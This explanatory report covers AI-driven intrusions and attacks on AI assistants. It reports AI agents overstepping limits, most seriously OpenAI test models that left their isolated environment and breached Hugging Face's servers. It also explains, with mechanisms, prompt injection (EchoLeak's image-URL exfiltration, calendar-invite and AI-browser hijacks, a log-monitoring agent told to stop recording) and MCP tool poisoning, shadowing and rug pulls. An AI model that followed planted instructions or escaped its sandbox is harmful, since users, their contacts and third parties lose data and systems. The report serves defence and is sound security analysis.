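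Google saw an attacker use a customised version of PentAGI, another open-source framework, against organisations in Asia between late August and early October 2026. The attacker used it for reconnaissance and to look for flaws, which is well short of a complete intrusion. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026) adds that Google found evidence of a China-linked group building its own automated framework.

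The security firm Kaspersky published a much more detailed account of attackers using CyberStrikeAI, a third framework, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. In the case Help Net Security describes, the attackers broke in manually through a database server, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed a small program that carried out commands from a model on the attackers' own server.

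Within two minutes, the agent had made sure it could survive a restart and had examined the machine. Mapping the network took about five hours. A few days later, the agent moved between machines, collected passwords and exported a database, all in less than an hour. The attackers still chose when to act. They took three to four days to get from installing the agent to controlling the network's administrator accounts, so the attack as a whole was much slower than its fastest steps suggest.

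### Fast but easy to notice

Google Threat Intelligence Group found that these frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity". Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* explains that the tools leave recognisable identifiers and traces in their code and generate a great deal of traffic. An agent usually tries everything it can, whereas a human intruder who wants to stay hidden tries a few likely passwords and waits. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that one ARTEX sequence produced 27 events in 23 seconds, too fast for a person at a keyboard.

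Google has written detection rules for ARTEX that look for unusual behaviour and volume. Ordinary protection can also work well against password guessing. Microsoft's systems locked out almost 98 percent of Storm-0940's attempts.

The noisy part of Storm-0940's campaign failed, but the group got into customers' tenants with valid application credentials, which produced far less traffic and looked like normal business activity. Noise also helps defenders only if they react in time. The FBI pointed out that ARTEX may set off alerts and still finish before defenders can organise a response. A three-hour intrusion that begins at midnight could be over before anyone arrives at work.

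Human operators can also make up for what the agents lack. A Vapor Panda operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's monitoring software. A careful group using quiet agents would also be missing from the evidence. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as the models improve, so I would be wary of assuming that their noisiness will help defenders for long.

### Google's timeline

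In February 2026, Google believed AI had brought attackers no "paradigm shift", ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported. On 8 September, Google still had not seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines on real targets. On 16 November, it described a paradigm shift and published a timeline of stages. It placed attackers at stage 5, with stage 6 one to three months away and stage 7 three to six months away.

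OhmyNews' *먹지도 자지도 않는 해커, 혼자 취약점 찾아 공격하는 AI* defines stage 5 as AI carrying out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Vapor Panda's campaign clearly qualifies, and so does GTG-1002 by Anthropic's account. GTG-1002 took place more than a year before Google's announcement, so reaching stage 5 is less of a change than the announcement suggests. The change in 2026 was in the number of groups doing it.

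Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks, which correspond to stage 7, within three to six months. Stage 6 presumably covers agents that complete an intrusion alone but use only simple methods that work on poorly defended targets. On that reading, an attack would reach stage 6 if a person entered a goal and the agents then broke in, moved through the network and stole the data without further instructions. The PaperCut campaign would not count, because its system stopped to ask for permission. exploit_agent would not count either on the published evidence, which covers finding flaws and running exploits but not a complete intrusion.

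Stage 7 would require the agents to do the same against a well-defended organisation, while staying hidden and changing their plans when a defender reacts. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that government-backed groups still have an advantage in long, sophisticated operations of this kind.

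On this timeline, stage 6 should arrive between mid-December 2026 and mid-February 2027, and stage 7 between then and mid-May. Their arrival will be hard to recognise because a victim's records can show commands arriving too fast for a person to type, but can't show that nobody was supervising. Researchers would need the attacker's own logs, which they usually get only when an attacker leaves a server open.

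Google has been less careful in its public statements than in its timeline. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026) quotes the slogan "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", which Google published while promoting its AI defence product. Weeks earlier, Nambiar had said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no human attacker involved. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off when they left the isolated test environment. OhmyNews, drawing on OpenAI's technical report, says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded data from four private code repositories. They took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one server to administrator-level control of several groups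 of servers. OpenAI said the agents were looking for a way to complete their test tasks, and that customer data was unaffected. It identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. CrowdStrike helped verify the main findings, so this case has had more outside checking than GTG-1002. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November, and Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the company rejects the allegations. The breach is strong evidence that agents can carry out a serious intrusion without a person directing them, but weaker evidence about what criminals can do now, because the main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI had not released.

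## Hidden instructions in ordinary content: EchoLeak

Attackers used the agents in the ARTEX and GTG-1002 intrusions. Security researchers also forecast that outsiders would hijack companies' own assistants through prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that the assistant reads for its user.

### Why a model can mistake text for instructions

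When an employee asks an assistant to summarise an email, software combines the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of the email into one sequence of tokens, which it passes to the model. If the email contains a sentence that reads like a request, the model may act on it, because its developers trained it to act on requests written in ordinary language.

Older software had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. Developers can mark where an email begins and ends and train the model to give the user's words priority, but the model's response still depends on how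 it weighs each sentence. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models therefore can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Their behaviour also varies between runs, so a malicious email that fails once may work on another attempt.

Ordinary work also blurs the line between text and instructions. If an accountant asks an assistant to deal with an invoice, the assistant has to follow the invoice's payment instructions. A model that ignored every instruction in a document could not do many of the tasks people want it for.

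In *Not what you've signed up for*, published in early 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues forecast attacks that would exploit this weakness. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could change the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat when the chatbot read the page from a browser sidebar. They also attacked code-completion tools and applications they had built on GPT-4.

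At the time, few assistants could do much more than talk, but companies were already connecting them to email and other services. Greshake and colleagues described an assistant that reads email, looks up personal data and sends messages. They warned that an email with planted instructions could make it send its owner's data to a stranger with no person involved. They also predicted prompts that spread from one email assistant to the next, which researchers later demonstrated with Morris II. The forecast gave no dates or probabilities, but it was specific enough that anyone could recognise the event when it happened.

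### How EchoLeak worked

Before answering an employee's question, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats for related passages and adds them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone who knows the employee's email address can therefore put text where Copilot may find it.

Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, used this to build an attack it named EchoLeak, which Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Suppose the target is the accountant at the machine-tool maker. The attacker sends an email that looks like a long staff guide. Microsoft had a filter to catch emails containing instructions for Copilot, but it let this one through because the instructions read as if they were meant for the accountant.

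The accountant does not have to open the email. A few days later, they ask Copilot how parental leave works. Copilot's search finds the email, which mentions parental leave among many other subjects, and adds it to the prompt along with the company's real documents.

The model now has the accountant's question, some internal documents and text in which a stranger asks for the most sensitive information available. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an outsider's text makes the model use data the outsider has no right to see.

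The attacker still has to get the data out, because an outsider can't see Copilot's answers. Aim Labs had the model put a picture in its answer, with the stolen text inside the picture's web address. A browser loads pictures automatically, so it sends out the stolen text when it requests that address. Microsoft had tried to prevent such leaks by having Copilot remove links to outside sites from its answers and by letting the browser load pictures only from approved addresses. But Copilot did not recognise some ways of writing a link, and one approved address belonged to a Microsoft service that passed requests on to other sites.

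Aim Labs called this the first "zero-click" flaw in a major AI application. The accountant clicks nothing, and the email could even keep Copilot from citing it as a source. But the accountant does have to ask Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, assumes a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. The attacker also gets only what is in Copilot's context at that moment, such as the conversation so far and the documents retrieved for it, and can't browse the company's files at will.

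Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* rates the flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10, and says customers had nothing to install because Microsoft had fixed it on its own side. Microsoft, which runs the service and was best placed to check, told Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers, although Ravia does not explain how Microsoft checked. EchoLeak therefore counts as a demonstrated flaw rather than one used in an attack.

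EchoLeak's novelty is debatable. When the fix came out, Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products, in which a model copies private data into the address of a link. Those leaks generally worked only if the user clicked the link or pointed the assistant at the attacker's material. EchoLeak required neither, so a criminal could send the same email to thousands of people and wait.

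Greshake and colleagues had expected prompt injection to need little technical skill. The text of the EchoLeak email was plain English and fit that expectation, but getting the data out took detailed knowledge of Microsoft's web services.

### The same weakness in Gemini and AI browsers

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, reads content that strangers can write, and can send information out. Copilot had all three, and so did Google's Gemini assistant in a case that Miggo Security disclosed in January 2026.

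The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack that starts with a calendar invitation containing instructions in its description. The instructions take effect only when the user asks Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then reads the invitation along with the other entries, writes a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, and gives the user a harmless reply. Under many companies' settings, the attacker could see the new event. Blocking outside links and images would not have stopped the leak, because the data left through the calendar itself. Google has fixed the flaw.

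AI browsers go further than either assistant because their agents act inside any account the user is logged in to. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the firm Zenity presented more than 20 security issues in browsers and browser extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* explains that browsers normally keep one website from interfering with another, but that this protection stops working once an agent can move between sites for the user.

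In one test, the researchers asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter. The sign-up page contained hidden instructions, and Atlas opened the user's WhatsApp account and messaged every contact, inviting them to sign up too. In another test, a calendar invitation let the researchers take over a PC through Perplexity's Comet browser in about five seconds, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*. Comet could write to files on the computer, a flaw that Perplexity has since fixed.

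Reports of the talk differ on which product did best. SC Media says only Chrome with Gemini did well, and that Google alone patched every flaw Zenity reported to it. The other companies said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, already knew of them or did not think them worth fixing. Gulf News says the researchers found Atlas's protections the most robust, though they still got past them. OpenAI received the findings in January and strengthened Atlas. NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* reports that the company then scheduled the browser's retirement for 9 August and carried the protections over to the ChatGPT app.

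Some of Zenity's attacks did damage without stealing anything. In Chrome, for example, the researchers had Gemini delete servers from a user's Amazon cloud account. Blocking the routes by which data can leave prevents theft, but it doesn't stop an agent with that much authority from doing damage after reading a stranger's text.

### What searches of the live web found

Zenity, Miggo and Aim Labs all attacked test accounts. To find out whether real attackers were using such attacks, Unit 42, Google, and Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) each searched live web pages for planted instructions. They published their results between March and May 2026.

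| Search | Material examined | What it found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 42 | its own telemetry, total not given | 12 cases described in detail, using 22 techniques between them and related pages |
| Google | monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages each | no total given; mostly pranks, search manipulation and notes to AI readers |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages |

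Khodayari and colleagues found such instructions on about one page in 100,000. Most follow a few recurring templates, and about 70% are in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as code comments. Many are not attacks in the ordinary sense. Some website owners use them to detect AI bots or protect their content.

Google first searched for typical phrases, then used Gemini to judge whether the text was out of place on its page, and finally had people check the results. The later steps were needed because most of the first matches were articles about prompt injection. The real injections included instructions for an AI reader to change its tone of voice, recommend one business over its rivals, or visit another page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few, crude attempts to steal data. It saw no significant use of the methods researchers published in 2025, which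 would include EchoLeak's.

Unit 42 sounds more alarmed, partly because it grades each case by the harm the instructions would cause if they worked. It found that 28.6% of the instructions were meant only to make a model produce irrelevant output, but 14.2% were meant to destroy data, which it rates as critical. One of these is a hidden line telling the model to delete its database. Google found similar lines but thought they were unlikely to succeed, and attributed most of them to individuals running experiments or playing pranks. Google's reading is more convincing, since a search engine's crawler or a chatbot summarising a page usually has no database to delete.

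Some of Unit 42's cases are plainly criminal. In December 2025 it found a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that screens advertisements to approve the page. Such attempts to get past AI moderators make up 9.5% of Unit 42's total according to its report's text, but 5.5% according to a chart. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which one fooled a working ad checker.

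Money is the other obvious motive. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation page for a Python package, with hidden instructions for AI coding agents to buy a $3 licence key. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and ran it with 26 models, four of which paid. In a second campaign, a fake cryptocurrency site fooled one model when Zscaler left out the genuine site and another when it showed the fake page alone, but none when it supplied the genuine site for comparison.

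Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which overstates it. The scam pages were real, but the only agents known to have paid were Zscaler's own, and they spent no real money. The criminals' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts, and it may have been used in earlier scams. The page also asked human visitors to pay. Ten related GitHub projects belong to the same operator, and one leads to a running-shoe site that is also among Unit 42's 12 cases, so separate reports partly describe the same people.

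To estimate how often such pages would work on an ordinary assistant, Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 tests on 13 models, using planted instructions of the kinds they had found. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell when the page kept its structure, which shows, for instance, whether a sentence comes from a comment or from the article. Larger models followed the instructions less often.

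Google saw the malicious category grow by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not say how many pages that was, so the rise could be small in absolute terms. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated because agents can now do more, which makes them more attractive targets.

### What web searches miss

EchoLeak used email and the Gemini attack used a calendar invitation, but web archives contain neither emails nor calendar invitations. Google's archive also leaves out most social media. The searches therefore can't show how often attackers use the routes that researchers consider most dangerous.

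Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that in July 2026 sellers on criminal forums were offering tools, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. One sample PDF puts the instructions in a part of the file that an assistant might never read. Proofpoint, an email security firm, had not yet seen the technique in regular or large-scale use. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while tricking people still works so well.

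Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* reports a more serious case second-hand. Adrien Merveille, Check Point's technical director for France, described a company that used AI agents to check its security logs for signs of intrusion. He said attackers put an instruction in a part of a web request that gets logged, and the agent stopped recording their activity until a later message told it to resume. If this happened as he describes, prompt injection has helped a real intrusion. But he names neither the company nor the attackers, so nobody else can check the story.

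### Can developers fix it, or only contain it?

Hardly anyone promises a complete fix. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. The disagreement is over whether to rely mainly on models and filters that resist planted instructions, or on strict limits that still apply when the model obeys them.

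To help models resist hidden instructions, developers mark untrusted text so the model can recognise it, a method called spotlighting. They also train models to rank the developer's and user's instructions above anything found in a document, and to resist examples of known attacks. Unit 42 says these methods reduce the threat to some extent and recommends also building protection into the system's design.

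Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions with three new attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other version in 11.

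That is a small test, and the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. Still, the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested. They attribute this to the way a tool that finds one successful trick keeps rewording it, so the model learns to resist a few tricks thoroughly and the rest hardly at all. A company's claim that it tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many different tricks those attacks used.

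Their system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 attempts still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. PromptGuard, a filter that discards any suspicious document, blocked slightly more than PIPETTE under one attack, but its agent finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks because the discarded documents held information it needed.

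Those are good results for training, but Willison argues that in security a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, since an attacker will look for the ones that get through and needs only one. He is right when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If an attack works 0.5% of the time and a criminal emails 1,000 employees, about five attempts should succeed, and the chance that none does is under 1%, assuming the attempts are independent. But his claim is too strong for the web, where most planted instructions are crude copies of one another, and a model that resists 99% of them removes most of the risk they pose.

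Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury, quoted in SC Media, wants "hard" boundaries in ordinary code instead of "soft" guidance that a model can reason its way around. For example, once an assistant has read an email from outside the company, the system could block it from contacting outsiders without a person's approval, however the email is worded. But an email assistant that has to ask before every reply saves its owner little time.

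Ravia proposes something in between, a check that runs while the assistant works and steps in when text from outside the company leads the assistant to seek internal data. Aim Labs developed such checks and its parent company offered them for sale, but the idea addresses what went wrong in Copilot more directly than a filter that looks for suspicious wording.

Hard limits can also have gaps. EchoLeak got past both Copilot's ban on outside links and the browser's list of approved addresses. Those gaps were ordinary software errors, which programmers can find and correct, but nobody knows how to correct a model so that it never follows a malicious instruction.

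A limit on one product may also fail to cover other products it can reach. In Zenity's tests, OpenAI's controls stopped Atlas from buying a tablet through the user's Amazon account. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus, which had read no hidden instructions, completed the purchase because the request appeared to come from the customer.

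## Tampered connectors: tool poisoning and postmark-mcp

Zenity's researchers had to plant text where a browser agent would come across it. An attacker who writes one of the agent's connectors doesn't have to, because the model reads the connector's description before starting a task. Many connectors come from developers the user has never heard of.

### How an agent gets its tools

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It connects a model to programs called MCP servers, each of which offers one or more tools. A server often runs on the user's own computer. In that case, the user downloads it from a public code library such as npm, which holds JavaScript packages, and it can then reach the same files as the user. Other MCP servers run on a company's machines, and the agent contacts them over the internet.

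Suppose the accountant at the machine-tool maker adds an email server to their assistant. The assistant's software, called the client, requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, such as a recipient and a subject. The client adds this to the model's context. When the accountant asks the assistant to remind a customer about a bill, the model uses the descriptions to choose the email tool and fills in the inputs. The client passes these to the server, which sends the email and returns the result.

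The accountant approves the connection at the start and may have to approve each email as well. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call and that clients show that person the inputs before making the call, but it doesn't require either.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP's development kits a month, four times the figure at the start of the year. Automated systems make some of these downloads, so the number of people using MCP must be far smaller.

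### Invariant Labs' warning

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs warned in its *MCP Security Notification* that clients put too much trust in tool descriptions. It gave the name tool poisoning to an attack in which a server's author hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, but the attacker doesn't depend on the assistant retrieving a particular email, because the client loads the description whenever the server is connected.

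Invariant Labs also warned of a "rug pull", in which a server changes a harmless tool description after the user has approved it. In "shadowing", a malicious server's description contains instructions for the model on how to use a trusted server's tool.

It tested poisoning and shadowing on Cursor, a popular AI coding agent. For poisoning, the researchers wrote a tool described as adding two numbers. The description also included instructions for the model to first read two files, one with the credentials for the user's other connections and one with a private key for logging in to other machines, and to pass their contents as an extra input. Cursor followed the instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window showed a shortened version that left out the stolen key.

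In the shadowing test, Cursor was connected to a trusted email server and a malicious server that again offered only an addition tool. When the user asked Cursor to email a named person, it sent the email to the attackers' address instead. Cursor never had to use the addition tool, so the user's log showed only the trusted email tool.

The researchers demonstrated these attacks with servers they had built, and Invariant Labs sold software to guard against such attacks. But others shared the concern. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) shows how, before anyone uses a tool, its description can mislead the model about the user's operating system and so change the commands it writes. Willison called shadowing "a huge issue" and traced it to the same weakness that allows other prompt injection.

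### postmark-mcp

Companies use the Postmark service to send email from their applications. Postmark published an official MCP server on GitHub but not on npm, so the name postmark-mcp was free there. On 15 September 2025 a developer with the username phanpak uploaded a copy of the official code to npm as postmark-mcp.

The first 15 versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to the developer's address, which neither the sender nor the recipient would see. The security firm Koi noticed the change and, later that month, announced it as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild.

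Koi stressed how much trust the package had earned. The developer seemed to be a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had many legitimate projects. Koi also described a tool that teams had come to rely on every day, but the dates don't support this. According to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), the developer published the first version on 15 September and had released a version newer than the malicious one by 17 September, so the 15 good versions covered about two days. Postmark's name and the developer's record probably persuaded more people than experience with the tool did.

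The estimates of the damage are also shaky. Koi assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and counted each as one organisation, for a total of 300. It then assumed 10 to 50 emails a day from each, or 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi called this a guess. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, which is plausible for a package that was on npm for about ten days. But npm also counts downloads by security scanners and automated copying services, and a burst of new versions attracts many such downloads. The real number of victims could be a small fraction of 300. Koi, Snyk and Postmark did not name any victims.

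The developer did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm, but copies that people had already installed kept running. Postmark said it had no connection with the package and told users to remove it, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords they had sent by email.

Snyk classed the postmark-mcp attack as a code backdoor. It did not involve tool poisoning, since the code that Snyk published contains no hidden instructions for a model. The assistant picked the right tool and filled in the right recipient, and the server then added the blind copy, as it would have done for any program that used it, with or without AI. An approval window that showed every input in full, one of the remedies for the Cursor attack, would have shown the accountant a normal email.

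The same ordinary kind of deception continued in 2026. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records an npm package that imitated the official MCP server for Postgres, a widely used database. During installation, before any model had used the package, a script collected details such as the computer's name and sent them out.

### Malicious skills

Most of the malicious add-ons that researchers found in 2026 were skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a particular job. Many were for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. Its users get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub.

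According to SC Media, Koi researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw assistant audited every skill then on ClawHub. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 341 of the 2,857 skills were malicious and 335 of those used the same trick. They looked useful, but their instructions told the user to install another program first, which was Atomic Stealer, an infostealer for Macs. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc.

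Other researchers have since counted malicious skills using automated scanners followed by manual checks. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) covers an older copy of ClawHub, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covers a larger collection, and *MalSkills* (2026) covers seven marketplaces.

| Count | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Koi, reported by The Hacker News | 2,857 | 341 (12%) |
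| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | a copy of ClawHub, plus 100 popular skills from another site | 76 |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 (0.27%) |

The 12% comes from a single marketplace in the middle of a campaign, when one group could upload hundreds of near-copies, so it is not a reliable estimate for skills in general. The count of 76 is too low as a total because the researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. It also includes copies of the same skill under different names. All four figures describe skills on offer, not infected computers.

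The methods have varied less than the totals suggest. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examines 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and finds a fake prerequisite in 607 of them, mostly the work of a few large campaigns. It concludes that most of this is conventional supply-chain abuse adapted to skills. An agent makes the abuse easier, though, because, as Unit 42 points out, a skill can use the agent's access to files, commands and logged-in accounts.

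A few skills do attack the model. *MalSkillBench* describes two that try to redefine the agent's identity and task. Invariant Labs had warned of a similar attack, with the hostile text in a tool's description instead of a skill's files.

### Exposed and flawed servers

A server can also be dangerous when its author is honest but careless, because strangers may be able to use its tools. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) collected possible MCP servers from eleven sources in July 2026 and confirmed from their responses that 640 were live. Active tests on 414 of them found 68 flaws worth reporting, including SQL injection. The search service Censys had found more than 21,000 MCP addresses open to the internet in May, so the tests covered about 2% of the likely total.

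Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a standard system for controlling who may use a service, though a server without OAuth can still restrict access with an API key. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find candidates, then kept those that completed an MCP handshake. Of the 7,973 remote servers surveyed, 40.55% had no authentication, a figure that *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) cites. Some of these servers only look up public information and have little to protect. Padilla's more worrying finding is that 687 tools could run commands on the server's machine with no access controls. However, 41.6% of the servers in one round of tests were gone three days later, so many were probably experiments.

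In the largest count, *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) searched the code of 14,353 of the 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026 for suspicious patterns. The scanner reported a serious weakness in 11.14% of them, usually that the server accepted connections without authentication. Kraishan then checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged only 56% to be real, including just 7 of 42 command injection findings. After correction, the share of servers with a serious weakness falls to about 7.6%.

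Few studies of this kind publish their scanner's error rate, and this one shows how much that rate matters. A registry entry also may not be a working program. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that only 48.8% of 400 randomly chosen npm servers responded properly when researchers tried to start them. Keyword searches can inflate counts too. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that a search for "MCP" in the US government's database of software flaws returned 116 entries in February 2026, of which 35 directly concerned open-source MCP servers.

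### Which of the forecast attacks have happened

Attackers have used the rug pull, but not in the form Invariant Labs described. The author of postmark-mcp changed the code after people had installed it and left the description unchanged. Shadowing and poisoned tool descriptions are still best classed as demonstrated. None of the incidents that Koi, Snyk and OSV documented used either technique, and in September 2026 Kraishan described tool poisoning as an attack that researchers had shown to be feasible in the lab. The nearest equivalent outside the lab is the skills that rewrite an agent's goals.

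The absence of cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because few people can see it. The official registry does not record tool descriptions, so it would not show that a description had changed after approval. Kraishan could only look for other changes, and found 370 servers that had moved to a different internet host while keeping the same registered name. A hijacking could explain such a move, but so could a developer switching hosting companies.

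Criminals also have little reason to use tool poisoning at the moment. Ordinary code is more reliable than an instruction that a model may not follow, and a fake prerequisite can get an infostealer onto the machine without fooling the agent.

### What the defences would have stopped

Invariant Labs recommended pinning, which means that the client uses only the exact version the user approved. This would have protected someone who had installed version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp, but anyone who installed it for the first time after 17 September would have pinned the malicious version. Pinning is also much weaker for remote servers, because the user never has the code. The client can check that the description has not changed, but the server's owner can start copying emails without changing it.

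Legitimate tools change a lot, too. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracks servers across versions and finds that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. If a client alerted users to every change, they would soon start clicking "approve" without looking, but a client that never updated would miss security fixes.

User review does not look promising. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) summarises a study in which many people struggled to identify malicious servers. Clients could at least show the full description, as Willison and Invariant Labs both wanted, though *MCP-38* (2026) notes that attackers can hide text with invisible characters. Software that compares descriptions would spot these better than a person.

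Servers can also label their tools, for example as "read-only", and clients can use these labels to decide when to ask for approval. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warn that a malicious server can label a tool read-only and then use it to delete files. Where a guarantee is needed, they recommend network controls or a sandbox, which confines a program to a few permitted files and connections.

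Narrow permissions of this kind would have worked very well against the attack on Cursor, because a tool that adds numbers does not need to read login keys. They would also limit what a malicious skill could steal. They would have done very little against postmark-mcp, which needed permission to send email and misused it. Snyk advised blocking the attacker's domain on the company's network, but Postmark's servers delivered the blind copies, so the stolen mail never travelled directly from the victim to the attacker. The company would have had to find the copies in its Postmark logs.

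The registries do some checking, but less than a user might expect. The official MCP Registry tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". It removes malware that it learns about, keeps servers with known security flaws, and leaves most of the checking to npm and similar sites. ClawHub has its own moderation system and scans skills with VirusTotal. Even so, *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on ClawHub and two other marketplaces with security checks. It is hard to judge the checks without knowing how many malicious skills they had already stopped, but a user can't treat a listing as proof of safety.

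Checking who published a server is easier than checking what it does. The official registry requires publishers to prove that they control any company web domain they use in a server's name. npm had no such check on the plain name "postmark-mcp", so anyone could have claimed it.

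## Coding assistants turned against their users: the Nx compromise

Malware on a programmer's computer may be able to use a coding assistant already installed there, so the attacker doesn't have to publish a malicious connector or skill and wait for someone to install it. Assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI run on the programmer's machine and take requests typed at the command line. In August 2025, malware hidden in Nx, a popular programming tool, tried to use them to look for secrets. In 2026, attackers also reached assistants through their settings files and through a public bug report.

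### Why an attacker wants the assistant

Suppose a programmer at the machine-tool maker asks an assistant to find out why the company's web shop keeps crashing. The assistant searches a few hundred files, reads the configuration, runs the shop's tests and downloads a missing package. To do this, it needs roughly the same access as the programmer, which usually includes files containing passwords and keys. GitGuardian (2025), a firm that searches for leaked credentials, notes that such tools often need elevated permissions and access to sensitive development environments.

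A security product might recognise a program that an intruder brought in to search the same files, but the assistant is already on the machine, logged in and trusted. Attackers have long misused legitimate tools already on a victim's machine, a practice called "living off the land". Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* cites the researcher Paul McCarty's view that using assistants this way is a clear evolution of that practice.

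Products that monitor behaviour also have trouble detecting a hijacked assistant, because assistants normally read files and run commands all day. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes a lab test by the security firm Darktrace. Starting with a compromised Linux machine and stolen Claude credentials, its researchers left jobs in a memory feature of Anthropic's platform. Claude Code carried them out and wrote back the results. In nine jobs, it mapped a simulated company network, found a password, identified its owner and copied out a 1 GB file. All the instructions and stolen data went through the Anthropic address that Claude Code normally uses. SesameOp hid its commands at OpenAI in a similar way, but did not use a model. Darktrace has not seen its own method in a real attack.

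### How the malicious versions reached users

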